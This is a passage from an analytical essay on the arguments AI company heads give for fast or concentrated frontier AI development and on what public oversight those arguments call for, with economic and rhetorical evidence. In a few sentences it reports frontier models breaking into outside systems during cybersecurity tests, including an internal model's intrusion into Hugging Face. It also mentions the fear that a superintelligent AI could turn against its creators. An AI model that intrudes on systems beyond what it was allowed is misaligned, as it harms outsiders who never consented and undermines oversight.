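# Justifications for fast or concentrated AI development, and the public oversight each one calls for

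## What is being justified, and to whom

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. Many people in the field expect this work to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, AI far more able than any person. Company heads and government officials give moral and political reasons for developing such systems quickly and for letting only a few actors control the strongest of them. They appeal to shared prosperity, the human cost of delay, national security, a duty to the nation, democratic process and the merits of a careful developer.

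A justification is a reason someone offers to show that a course of action is morally or politically acceptable. To judge one, people need to know which course of action it supports and who could object. They also need to ask whether a good reason for acting gives the actor a right to act on everyone's behalf.

### How few, how much, how fast

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, names five developers as the best resourced: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta. At the end of 2025 they together used probably less than half of the world's AI compute, the specialised chips on which developers train and run models. OpenAI's share was around 10 to 15 per cent. Ownership of the chips is more concentrated. By another Epoch AI count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent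 at the start of 2024. Only Google and Meta appear on both lists. Concentration can therefore mean control of the best models or control of the chips, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

Resources do not determine who reaches the frontier, either. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, and it came with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

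Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to an October tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Most of the money goes to AI, and some of it builds capacity that other developers rent. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year before. It is uncertain whether this can continue. Together with Oracle, they spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce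 a cut within six months.

Capability is harder to put into one figure, and much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic produces 80 per cent of its code with its own tool, Claude Code, and that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. OpenAI also credited an internal version of Astra, then unreleased, with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and computer science. That same summer, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These scattered observations don't establish a rate of progress, but they make it hard to treat fast development as a private matter between a company and its customers.

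### From one company's promise to rival programmes

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, according to Euronews (2026). In it, OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. OpenAI justified staying at the cutting edge on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects on society. But it also promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI cited this clause in a later essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, and called for a global conversation about how to govern AGI systems, distribute their benefits and share access to them.

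By April 2026 OpenAI's emphasis had changed. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, and he preferred the second. He wrote that democratic processes should shape the key decisions about AI, so that laboratories do not make them alone. He cited his belief in universal prosperity to justify OpenAI's buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue. Euronews observed that the new text omits the promise to stop and assist a rival, though Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before it proceeds.

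In July 2026, the heads of several companies published competing proposals. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a commercial and geopolitical race was outpacing scientific understanding. He proposed an American standards body to test frontier models before release. Ten days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted an open letter defending open weights, whose signatories warned that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that he opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and tighter control of chip sales to China.

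On 28 July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarises his article. The same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which means limiting its speed across many developers at once. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

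Axios describes these documents as competing theories of danger. Huang and Zuckerberg fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei and the pacing signatories fear that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Another change since 2018 matters more for oversight. OpenAI once offered to restrain itself, alone, for the sake of a safer rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, the common view among developers was that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, and they looked to the federal government. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026).

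### Four claims that travel together

Someone who defends frontier AI development may be defending any of four things: building advanced AI at all, building it fast, leaving it to only a few actors, or leaving it to one particular actor. Public statements tend to defend these together, but a reason that supports one may not support another.

The hope that AI will speed up drug discovery is a reason to build AI, but not necessarily to build it fast. Hassabis holds this hope and also argues, without inconsistency, that the field must give itself more time than it is now taking. Talk of inevitability often hides the difference between the case for AI and the case for speed. In *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Faisal Hoque separates a weak sense of inevitability, in which existing knowledge and commercial incentives will not vanish, from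 a strong sense, in which superintelligence and a vast build-out must follow. He accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one, because the build-out needs chips, energy, land, capital and customers, and people can withhold all of these. He compares AI to nuclear power. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted more than 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but in March 2026 there were 96, even though people still knew how to build them.

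If people would gain enough from having capable AI soon to justify speed, that may well be a reason for more developers. In the post that PPC Land quotes, Huang says that open models accelerate the spread of AI, so on his view speed and wide distribution go together. A proponent of concentration can answer that only a few companies can afford frontier training, but that is a separate claim about costs and needs its own evidence. The spending figures lend it some support, while Kimi K3 is evidence against it.

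The last step is to justify OpenAI's place among those few actors. If a model makes it easier to create a new pathogen, a possibility Altman raises, then perhaps few actors should hold it, but it does not follow that OpenAI should be one of them. The Charter recognized this. It counted OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI, and the stop-and-assist clause gave that position practical consequences.

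The four claims also face different kinds of objection. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons treats justification as largely a matter of rebutting objections, which he divides into noncomparative ones (the act is wrong) and comparative ones (something else would be better). One might defend building AI at all by showing only that it wrongs nobody. The other three claims are comparative on their face, since they favor a faster pace over a slower one, fewer developers over more, or one developer over others. Simmons adds in a note that nobody justifies an institution by showing that it is better than the worst imaginable alternative, and the same applies to a developer that compares itself only with its most reckless rival.

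### Good results and the right to decide

Even if a developer establishes all four claims, it does not follow that the developer may decide for everyone else. Simmons's main distinction, between justification and legitimacy, explains why. On his account, justifying a state means showing that a realisable type of state is morally acceptable and preferable to the feasible alternatives to having a state. Legitimacy is a particular state's exclusive right to impose binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they do not. In the view Simmons takes from John Locke, justification depends on an institution's general virtues, while legitimacy depends on its actual dealings with each person, above all on that person's free consent.

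His analogy is with a business, which can be efficient, generous and useful, and have contented customers, without having any right to make you a customer. We also don't usually think that someone who gives people benefits they didn't ask for gains a right to direct them.

Simmons is writing about states, and an AI developer does not claim anyone's obedience, so applying his account to developers needs an argument. A Lockean will begin by siding with the company, because Locke thought people may set up whatever arrangements they like among themselves, since doing so leaves everybody else as free as before. But a frontier developer does not leave outsiders as they were when its model breaks into the systems of an organisation that never agreed to take part in a test. The developer's decisions about how much risk to accept, and when, are also decisions about outsiders' risk. For AI, then, legitimacy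 is best understood as the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others, and an actor does not gain that right by producing good results.

Popularity does not establish legitimacy either. Many social scientists follow Max Weber and call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe in its authority, but Simmons objects that a state could then increase its own legitimacy by indoctrinating them. The same applies to products, because a person who signs up for a chatbot accepts its terms of service only for themselves, not for a neighbour who has never used one. The Washington Examiner cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Their concern is a reason to listen to them, but it does not by itself settle who has the right to decide.

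On a rival view, which Simmons associates with Kant, people can enjoy their rights only under a common coercive law, so everyone is obliged to join a civil society, and the necessity that justifies the state also makes it legitimate. Simmons objects that a duty to join some civil society is not yet a duty to obey the particular state one lives in. A Kantian may be able to answer this objection, but the argument still concerns public law that binds everyone reciprocally. It might help legitimize a legislature that licenses frontier training, but it is hard to see how it could do the same for a company that in effect licenses itself.

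The Lockean test is severe, because hardly any existing government has the actual consent of everyone it governs. A reader who finds it too severe can substitute a weaker test, such as fair elections, and keep the distinction.

### The people to whom developers owe reasons

Citizens of the developer's own state have the most familiar claim to a justification. They live with the risks and the data centres, and they can respond through institutions, including the state legislatures that have passed frontier safety laws.

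People outside the United States share many of the risks but have much less say. Hassabis writes that the technology will affect the entire planet, and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it owes its duty to humanity. Yet the pacing signatories addressed their request to the US government, which Brazilians and Kenyans cannot vote for. Some justifications also lose their force abroad. American military advantage may satisfy an American citizen but give someone elsewhere no reason to accept the danger, or a reason to resist it.

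People not yet born cannot vote or consent, so a theory that bases legitimacy on consent cannot justify a developer's decisions to them. A developer can still justify the world they will inherit, and it needs the strongest justification for steps that nobody can undo. Amodei, in his post for Anthropic, points out that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after release, and he fears that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military superiority. Later generations would have to live with the consequences of either. They would also go without any benefits that an overcautious generation failed to pass on, so it would be a mistake to assume they would favour delay.

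### The three parts of public oversight

Public oversight is the power of public bodies to obtain information about AI development, to judge it, and to correct or stop it.

Information covers what a developer is training, how it uses the result internally, what its tests found and what has gone wrong. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports state laws that emphasise whistleblower protection and public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the pacing letter, argues in a comment reprinted by thezvi that democratic decisions are impossible when the public and policymakers lack the facts. He wants disclosure to cover training and internal deployment. This is important because Hassabis's proposal has laboratories share models up to 30 days before release, and the OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging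 Face was internal.

Judgement means that someone other than the developer decides whether the evidence is good enough. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought everyone at the frontier accepted third-party testing. They disagree about who should do it. OpenAI wants Congress to require evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Hassabis would put independent experts on the board of his standards body but draw most of its money from industry. At first, the body would develop its tests in consultation with the laboratories it examines. He has a practical reason for industry funding, since testing at this level needs expensive staff and compute, but the arrangement leaves the body dependent on the companies it tests.

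Power to correct is the ability to make a developer repair, delay, withdraw or abandon a system. The US government used it twice in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. One government therefore has this power over particular models, but no public body yet has it over the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The pacing signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control that pace, and the laboratories are free to ignore the state lawmakers' appeal.

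A public body can have one part of oversight without the others. Britain's AI Security Institute has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, through which it can get information and form a judgement. But the institute cannot halt a training run in the United States, even if its own experts consider the run a danger to people in Britain.

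## How to turn a public statement into an argument that can be checked

Readers have to identify a developer's reasons before they can judge them. Company heads mostly give their reasons in essays, interviews and testimony that mix forecasts, hopes and moral claims. A reader can be persuaded without quite knowing which claims they have accepted.

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts. An argument has a claim, data that support it, and a warrant, which is the general rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim. In his example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin added backing for the warrant (here, the statutes), a qualifier such as "presumably", and conditions of rebuttal (for example,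 that both of Harry's parents were aliens). In arguments for building AI, the data are often predictions and the warrant is a moral premise, which speakers tend to leave out because it seems too obvious to state.

A reader can apply the scheme to a public statement in this order:

1. Quote the conclusion in the speaker's own words, hedges included.
2. List the factual premises, adding any that the argument needs and the speaker does not give.
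3. State the moral premise that links the facts to the conclusion. If the speaker gives none, supply the most modest one that would do the job.
4. Mark what the argument supports: building advanced AI at all, building it fast, leaving it to a few actors, or leaving it to one in particular.
5. Write down what would show each factual premise false, and by when.
6. Note who bears the cost if a premise is false.

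It is best to decide what would falsify a premise before looking at the evidence, because afterwards it is tempting to reinterpret the premise to fit. The moral premise is sometimes easy to find, as when the software company Palantir claims that technology companies owe a duty to the nation, or when OpenAI's 2026 principles invoke universal prosperity. It is harder to find in two essays from 2024.

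### Altman's case for abundant compute

Sam Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website in September 2024. Its best-known sentence is a forecast, that superintelligence may arrive in "a few thousand days". The conclusion comes elsewhere. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, picks out as the real substance Altman's statement that "we need to drive down the cost of compute and make it abundant", and reads it as a request for governments to help with power and other resources. The argument seems to be this:

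1. Deep learning gets predictably better as developers give it more compute and data.
2. Better AI will bring massive prosperity.
3. Without enough infrastructure, AI will be scarce, a cause of wars and mostly a tool for rich people.
4. Society ought to put AI into the hands of as many people as possible.
5. So society ought to make compute cheap and abundant.

The moral premise about access is a reconstruction. Altman writes only "if we want to" spread AI widely, which gives no reason to anyone who doesn't want to. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) quotes an explicit moral claim from his essay, that the upside is so tremendous that "we owe it to ourselves, and the future" to work out how to navigate the risks. But this is a duty to deal with risks, which people could fulfil by going slowly.

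So the argument supports building infrastructure and sharing access to it. It does not support reaching superintelligence quickly, because using chips to serve an existing model to more people satisfies the premise about access at least as well as using them to train a stronger model. The argument also gives no reason to favor OpenAI over other developers.

The premise about rich people can be tested, but it makes infrastructure necessary for wide access, not sufficient. According to an article in Fast Company Middle East, AI seems more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few people with the resources and skills to apply it. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* reports a later post in which Altman wrote that the price per token, the unit of text that models process, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Yet the five largest owners' share of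 the world's AI compute grew over 2024 and 2025. AI can become cheaper to use while its ownership becomes more concentrated, so anyone testing the premise has to decide which of the two it concerns.

The forecast is much harder to test, and legislators can't wait for its date to pass before deciding whether to rely on it. Siegler calculated that 3,000 days would end in December 2032. He thought any number under 10,000 days was a fair reading, which could put the date as late as February 2052. Altman added that it might take longer.

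On jobs, Altman wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he said AI could upset the balance of power between labour and capital, and that he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. The two remarks are compatible, since people could have plenty to do and little power to bargain over pay. But then the earlier remark doesn't address workers' worries about income, and much of the harm would fall on workers if Altman's optimism proved wrong. Investors would be the first to lose money if the build-out proved unneeded. His confidence that "we will solve the remaining problems" would put the most people at risk if it were misplaced, because, as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) points out, he does not address the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators.

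### Amodei's two arguments

The following month, Dario Amodei published a far longer essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thinks it could come as early as 2026, but he sets timing aside in the essay. He assumes that powerful AI arrives reasonably soon and asks what would happen over the five to ten years after that, so the essay isn't evidence that such AI is coming.

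A biologist could examine the premises of his argument about health. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, because a small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, and because many could have been made years earlier. For instance, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. From this he guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. The central premise would be false if laboratories used AI of the kind he describes and major discoveries came no faster because work with cells, animals and clinical trials still limited their speed.

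The moral premise that children shouldn't die of diseases we can prevent is about as secure as moral premises get. It supports building the technology, but an argument for speed also requires a claim about the harm delay would do. Amodei says in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, which weighs against speed. If his estimate of the pace is too high, society will have run the risks of powerful AI for a smaller benefit. People in the poorest countries would probably wait longest, since even by his own guess only about half of the health benefits would reach them within five to ten years.

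Another argument in the same essay does support speed and concentration. Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead by protecting the supply chain behind powerful AI, expanding fast, and denying or delaying its rivals' access to chips. His moral premise is that AI-powered authoritarianism is too terrible to contemplate, so democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. His factual premises are that the coalition can get ahead and stay there for long enough, that other countries will accept its bargain, and that its members will remain democracies. The first premise would fail if rivals kept pace despite the chip controls, and Kimi K3 is at least some evidence that they can. Amodei himself treats the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country as unsettled. People outside the coalition would also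 have to live with terms they did not help set.

This argument supports a role for a few states, but it doesn't establish one for Anthropic or any other company. It is also independent of the argument about health, because a reader can be moved by the prospect of curing cancer without agreeing to a contest for military superiority.

### How the essays persuade

Emilio Barkett, of Columbia University, compared the same two essays in February 2026 using critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording, framing and omission build a picture of the world, and how that picture relates to the writer's position. He reads each essay separately, then looks for what they share despite differences in length and style. He treats both as attempts to establish a "sociotechnical imaginary", a collective vision of a desirable future that institutions sustain and perform in public.

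Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both texts. In what he calls self-exemption, the writer rejects the role of prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan. Teleological naturalisation presents AGI as the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions and investments, as when Altman describes a progression from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age. In qualified acknowledgement, the writer concedes a risk, then moves on without letting it affect the conclusion. Implicit indispensability makes the company seem essential to the future without presenting it as a business, partly by using "we" to mean sometimes the firm and sometimes humanity.

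A public statement may be missing a premise where it presents a development as historically inevitable or says that "we" are building the future. In the first case, somebody has made a choice and may owe a reason for it. In the second, a reader can replace "we" with the company's name and check whether the sentence still sounds true.

Altman's line that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will" contains no moral premise, so it can support different arguments. In his essay, it leads into an appeal for wide access. OpenAI (2024) repeated it in a November policy blueprint to support the case for keeping America's lead. There it appears next to a warning about China's progress, before a call for a national strategy. OpenAI (2025) used the line again in an infrastructure blueprint the following September.

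Barkett infers that the two companies' position at least partly explains the shared pattern, since competitors with different cultures had reasons to sound different. Two texts are weak evidence for this. He grants that imitation, coordination or market pressure may explain some of the likeness, and that he has neither a comparable firm as a negative case nor evidence of how readers received the essays. He also overstates how rarely Amodei mentions Anthropic, counting two mentions where there are at least four. And some of Amodei's concessions do change his forecasts. For example, Amodei is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year because experiments take time. None of this shows whether the premises are true, and Barkett does not claim that it does.

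### What witnesses and senators took for granted

Essays and their assumptions also reach legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded the testimony statement by statement, mostly in passages of about three lines, and grouped the passages into themes.

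Industry witnesses repeatedly made three assumptions, which senators then adopted. One was that AI has tremendous potential benefits. Altman told the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that could one day help with problems like curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualifications. Because qualifications can be lost when a claim is repeated, the procedure begins with a quotation.

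Another assumption was that AI development is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been right, but his prediction was partly about his own conduct, because legislators help decide whether development is restricted.

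Leach calls the remaining assumption AI nationalism, the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. One company head warned senators against China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy. Leach sees a contradiction between calling AI inevitable and calling it so fragile that regulation would stall it. The two claims are compatible if AI is coming regardless and only America's lead is fragile. But then inevitability is no longer an argument against regulation, and the whole case depends on the value of the lead.

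Leach gives representative examples but no frequencies, so we can't tell from the study how dominant these assumptions were. Leach's counts are also inconsistent, since industry makes up "ten of sixteen participants" in one place but 21 people testify in another. At least two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the witnesses did not completely agree. Leach also judges that the technology will never live up to its promises, but this is a forecast that coding testimony cannot establish.

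### Interested speakers

When Altman published his essay, OpenAI was reportedly closing an investment round that valued the company at about $150 billion. Axios noted that this gave him plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could become. Siegler also calls the essay's appeal self-serving, but agrees with much of it. These two judgments are compatible, because showing that Altman gains from a conclusion does not refute any premise that leads to it. For example, whether scarce compute makes AI expensive does not depend on who says so.

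A speaker's stake in a claim matters when their word is the evidence for it. Altman told Axios (2026) in September to "Take our word for it" when he promised much more capable models soon. He was better placed than almost anyone to know, but he also stood to gain from being believed. A listener should give his word less weight than the same statement from someone equally informed who had nothing to gain, and should ask for test results or independent access to the model instead. How much less weight depends on how soon an error would come to light. An error about a model due within months would be found much sooner than an error about what will happen in a few thousand days.

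A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as does Amodei's admission that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. Warnings of danger may not qualify, because a warning that a product is alarmingly powerful also advertises it. The same test applies to critics and rivals. A developer that has fallen behind could gain from a slowdown, and Jensen Huang, who defends open-weight models, sells chips to people who run them.

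### From "will" to "may"

Perhaps the most common error is to treat a forecast as if it were a moral reason. In a later post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, Altman writes that with 10 gigawatts of compute AI could "maybe" cure cancer, or could instead tutor every student on earth. Since no one wants to choose between them, he concludes, "let's go build". He leaves out a premise about how large a chance of a cure would justify how much expense and danger, and for whom. Someone might well be able to supply that premise, since even a small chance of curing cancer is worth a great deal, but they would then have to compare the project with other uses of the same money, including cancer research.

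A related mistake is to treat AGI's inevitability as permission to build it. The best defence of this view is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if no one can prevent AGI, no one is obliged to. That may be correct, but a developer can still control its own participation, pace and precautions. The fact that everyone eventually dies does not excuse murder. Inevitability also weakens the appeal to benefits, because a company can take credit for making cures available sooner, more safely or more widely, but not for cures that would have come without it. Amodei is more careful. He thinks that because AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable, effort does more good when it goes into reducing the risks.

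In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI wrote that because the upside of AGI is so great, it did not believe it "possible or desirable" for society to stop its development forever. A great upside can make stopping undesirable, but showing that it makes stopping impossible requires a further premise about how people and governments respond to incentives. The claim is also only about stopping forever, so someone who wants a two-year delay can accept it in full.

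## Shared prosperity as a reason to build fast

Altman's 2024 essay left its moral premise unstated, but his principles of April 2026 supply one. Under the heading of universal prosperity, Altman writes that OpenAI wants a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. He uses this to defend things OpenAI does that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of compute on small revenue and pushing for data centres all over the world. His argument seems to be this:

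1. Building on a very large scale, along with new technology, makes computing much cheaper.
2. Cheap computing puts capable AI into everyone's hands.
3. People who have capable AI will create new value, especially through science, and greatly improve life for everyone.
4. A future in which everyone can have an excellent life is worth heavy spending and financial risk now.
5. So OpenAI is right to spend far ahead of its revenue.

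The spending is heavy. OpenAI spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). Anthropic, whose executives also promise widely shared benefits, has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

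The third step combines two claims, that output will grow and that people will share in the growth. Altman treats them as separate, writing that governments may need to consider new economic models for prosperity to be "widely shared". The policy paper that accompanies OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) goes further and warns that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder). OpenAI therefore concedes that building a lot of infrastructure won't by itself spread the proceeds.

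Like the case in Altman's 2024 essay, this argument supports scale more directly than speed, unless waiting would do serious harm, such as deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. Altman even says that society and technology shape each other and that this "requires time".

### How much output might grow

Economists' estimates of AI's effect over a decade differ by a factor of more than twenty, even excluding the most radical forecasts. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, gives one of the lowest. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the US economy, and that companies will find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Based on early experiments, he assumes an average saving on these tasks of 27 per cent of labour costs, or about 14 per cent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6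 per cent by 14 per cent gives a rise over the whole decade of roughly 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. With some extra investment, he expects GDP to be around 1 per cent higher.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) but interpret the evidence on exposure, adoption and cost savings differently. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could add about 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth. Over ten years, Aghion and Bunel's median compounds to about 7 per cent and the Goldman Sachs estimate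 to about 16 per cent. If pay rose at the same rate as productivity, someone earning $50,000 now would, after ten years, earn about $330 more a year on Acemoglu's estimate, $3,500 more on Aghion and Bunel's median and $8,000 more on the Goldman Sachs estimate.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether world growth could speed up about tenfold if AI could replace human labour almost everywhere. Companies could copy AI workers, so extra output would pay for more workers, who would produce more output. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that such growth is plausible but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

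The main disagreement is over whether AI will make a limited set of existing tasks cheaper or do most work, including research. Acemoglu doesn't expect AI to transform science within ten years, and the experiments behind his cost savings used models from 2022 or earlier. Altman's hopes depend on new science. Acemoglu's figure therefore indicates what the build-out would be worth without that science, but it doesn't refute Altman. One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, less than half of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because those companies serve the whole world and build things besides AI. Still, justifying spending on this scale by its results requires one of the higher estimates.

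Recent data give the higher estimates some support. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade, and that the benefits of AI were beginning to appear. But one good year of data is not enough to separate the effect of AI from other causes. For example, building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it is useful.

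*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, looks at individual workers instead. The researchers surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1 per cent. Their surveys ended in 2024, before companies had models that could work alone for hours.

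Customers have since begun to pay much more for AI. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Anews. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly a third of one per cent of US output for that quarter, though many of the buyers are abroad. This spending makes the lowest estimates look doubtful, but it doesn't establish the highest ones, since companies can overpay for a new technology while they find out what it is good for.

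### Who has gained so far

The best evidence for Altman's view of sharing is the falling price of a given level of AI performance, measured by the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that this price had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions had fallen by a factor of about 40 a year. Few products have ever become cheaper so quickly, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection benefits. But households spend most of their money on needs such as housing, food and care, so cheap AI makes people better off on a large scale only if it also lowers those costs or raises pay.

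The evidence on pay and jobs is less encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Because the 13 per cent is a relative fall, it doesn't show how many jobs were lost, and the researchers can't fully exclude other causes, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. If AI is the cause, the early losses have fallen on people with little experience and few savings.

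Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* raises the wider worry that as machines produce more of the value, wealth will go to those who "own the robots". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share was above 60 per cent at the start of the century, and most of the fall came before people used chatbots at work, so Noema is partly describing an older trend.

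Workers can earn more even as labour's share of income falls, if output grows enough. Suppose that labour's share falls from 54 to 50 per cent over a decade. If AI has raised output by 16 per cent, workers together earn about 7 per cent more than they would have without either change. If it has raised output by only 1 per cent, they earn over 6 per cent less. People who expect modest growth therefore have more reason to insist on a mechanism for sharing it.

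In poorer countries, use of AI is rising quickly from a low base. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that by May 2025 ChatGPT was gaining users over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. But Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 per cent in the Global South. It also estimated that the gap had widened since the first half of the year.

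OpenAI offers its own evidence in its June policy agenda. It says that ChatGPT is free and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, mirroring the global workforce. The income comparison is weak evidence because the great majority of workers in every country earn less than $100,000, so it could hold even if only the richest quarter of humanity used ChatGPT. The free service is better evidence, because only about 8.5 per cent of weekly users pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The remaining question is how far the free version falls behind the paid one.

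### What would count as shared prosperity

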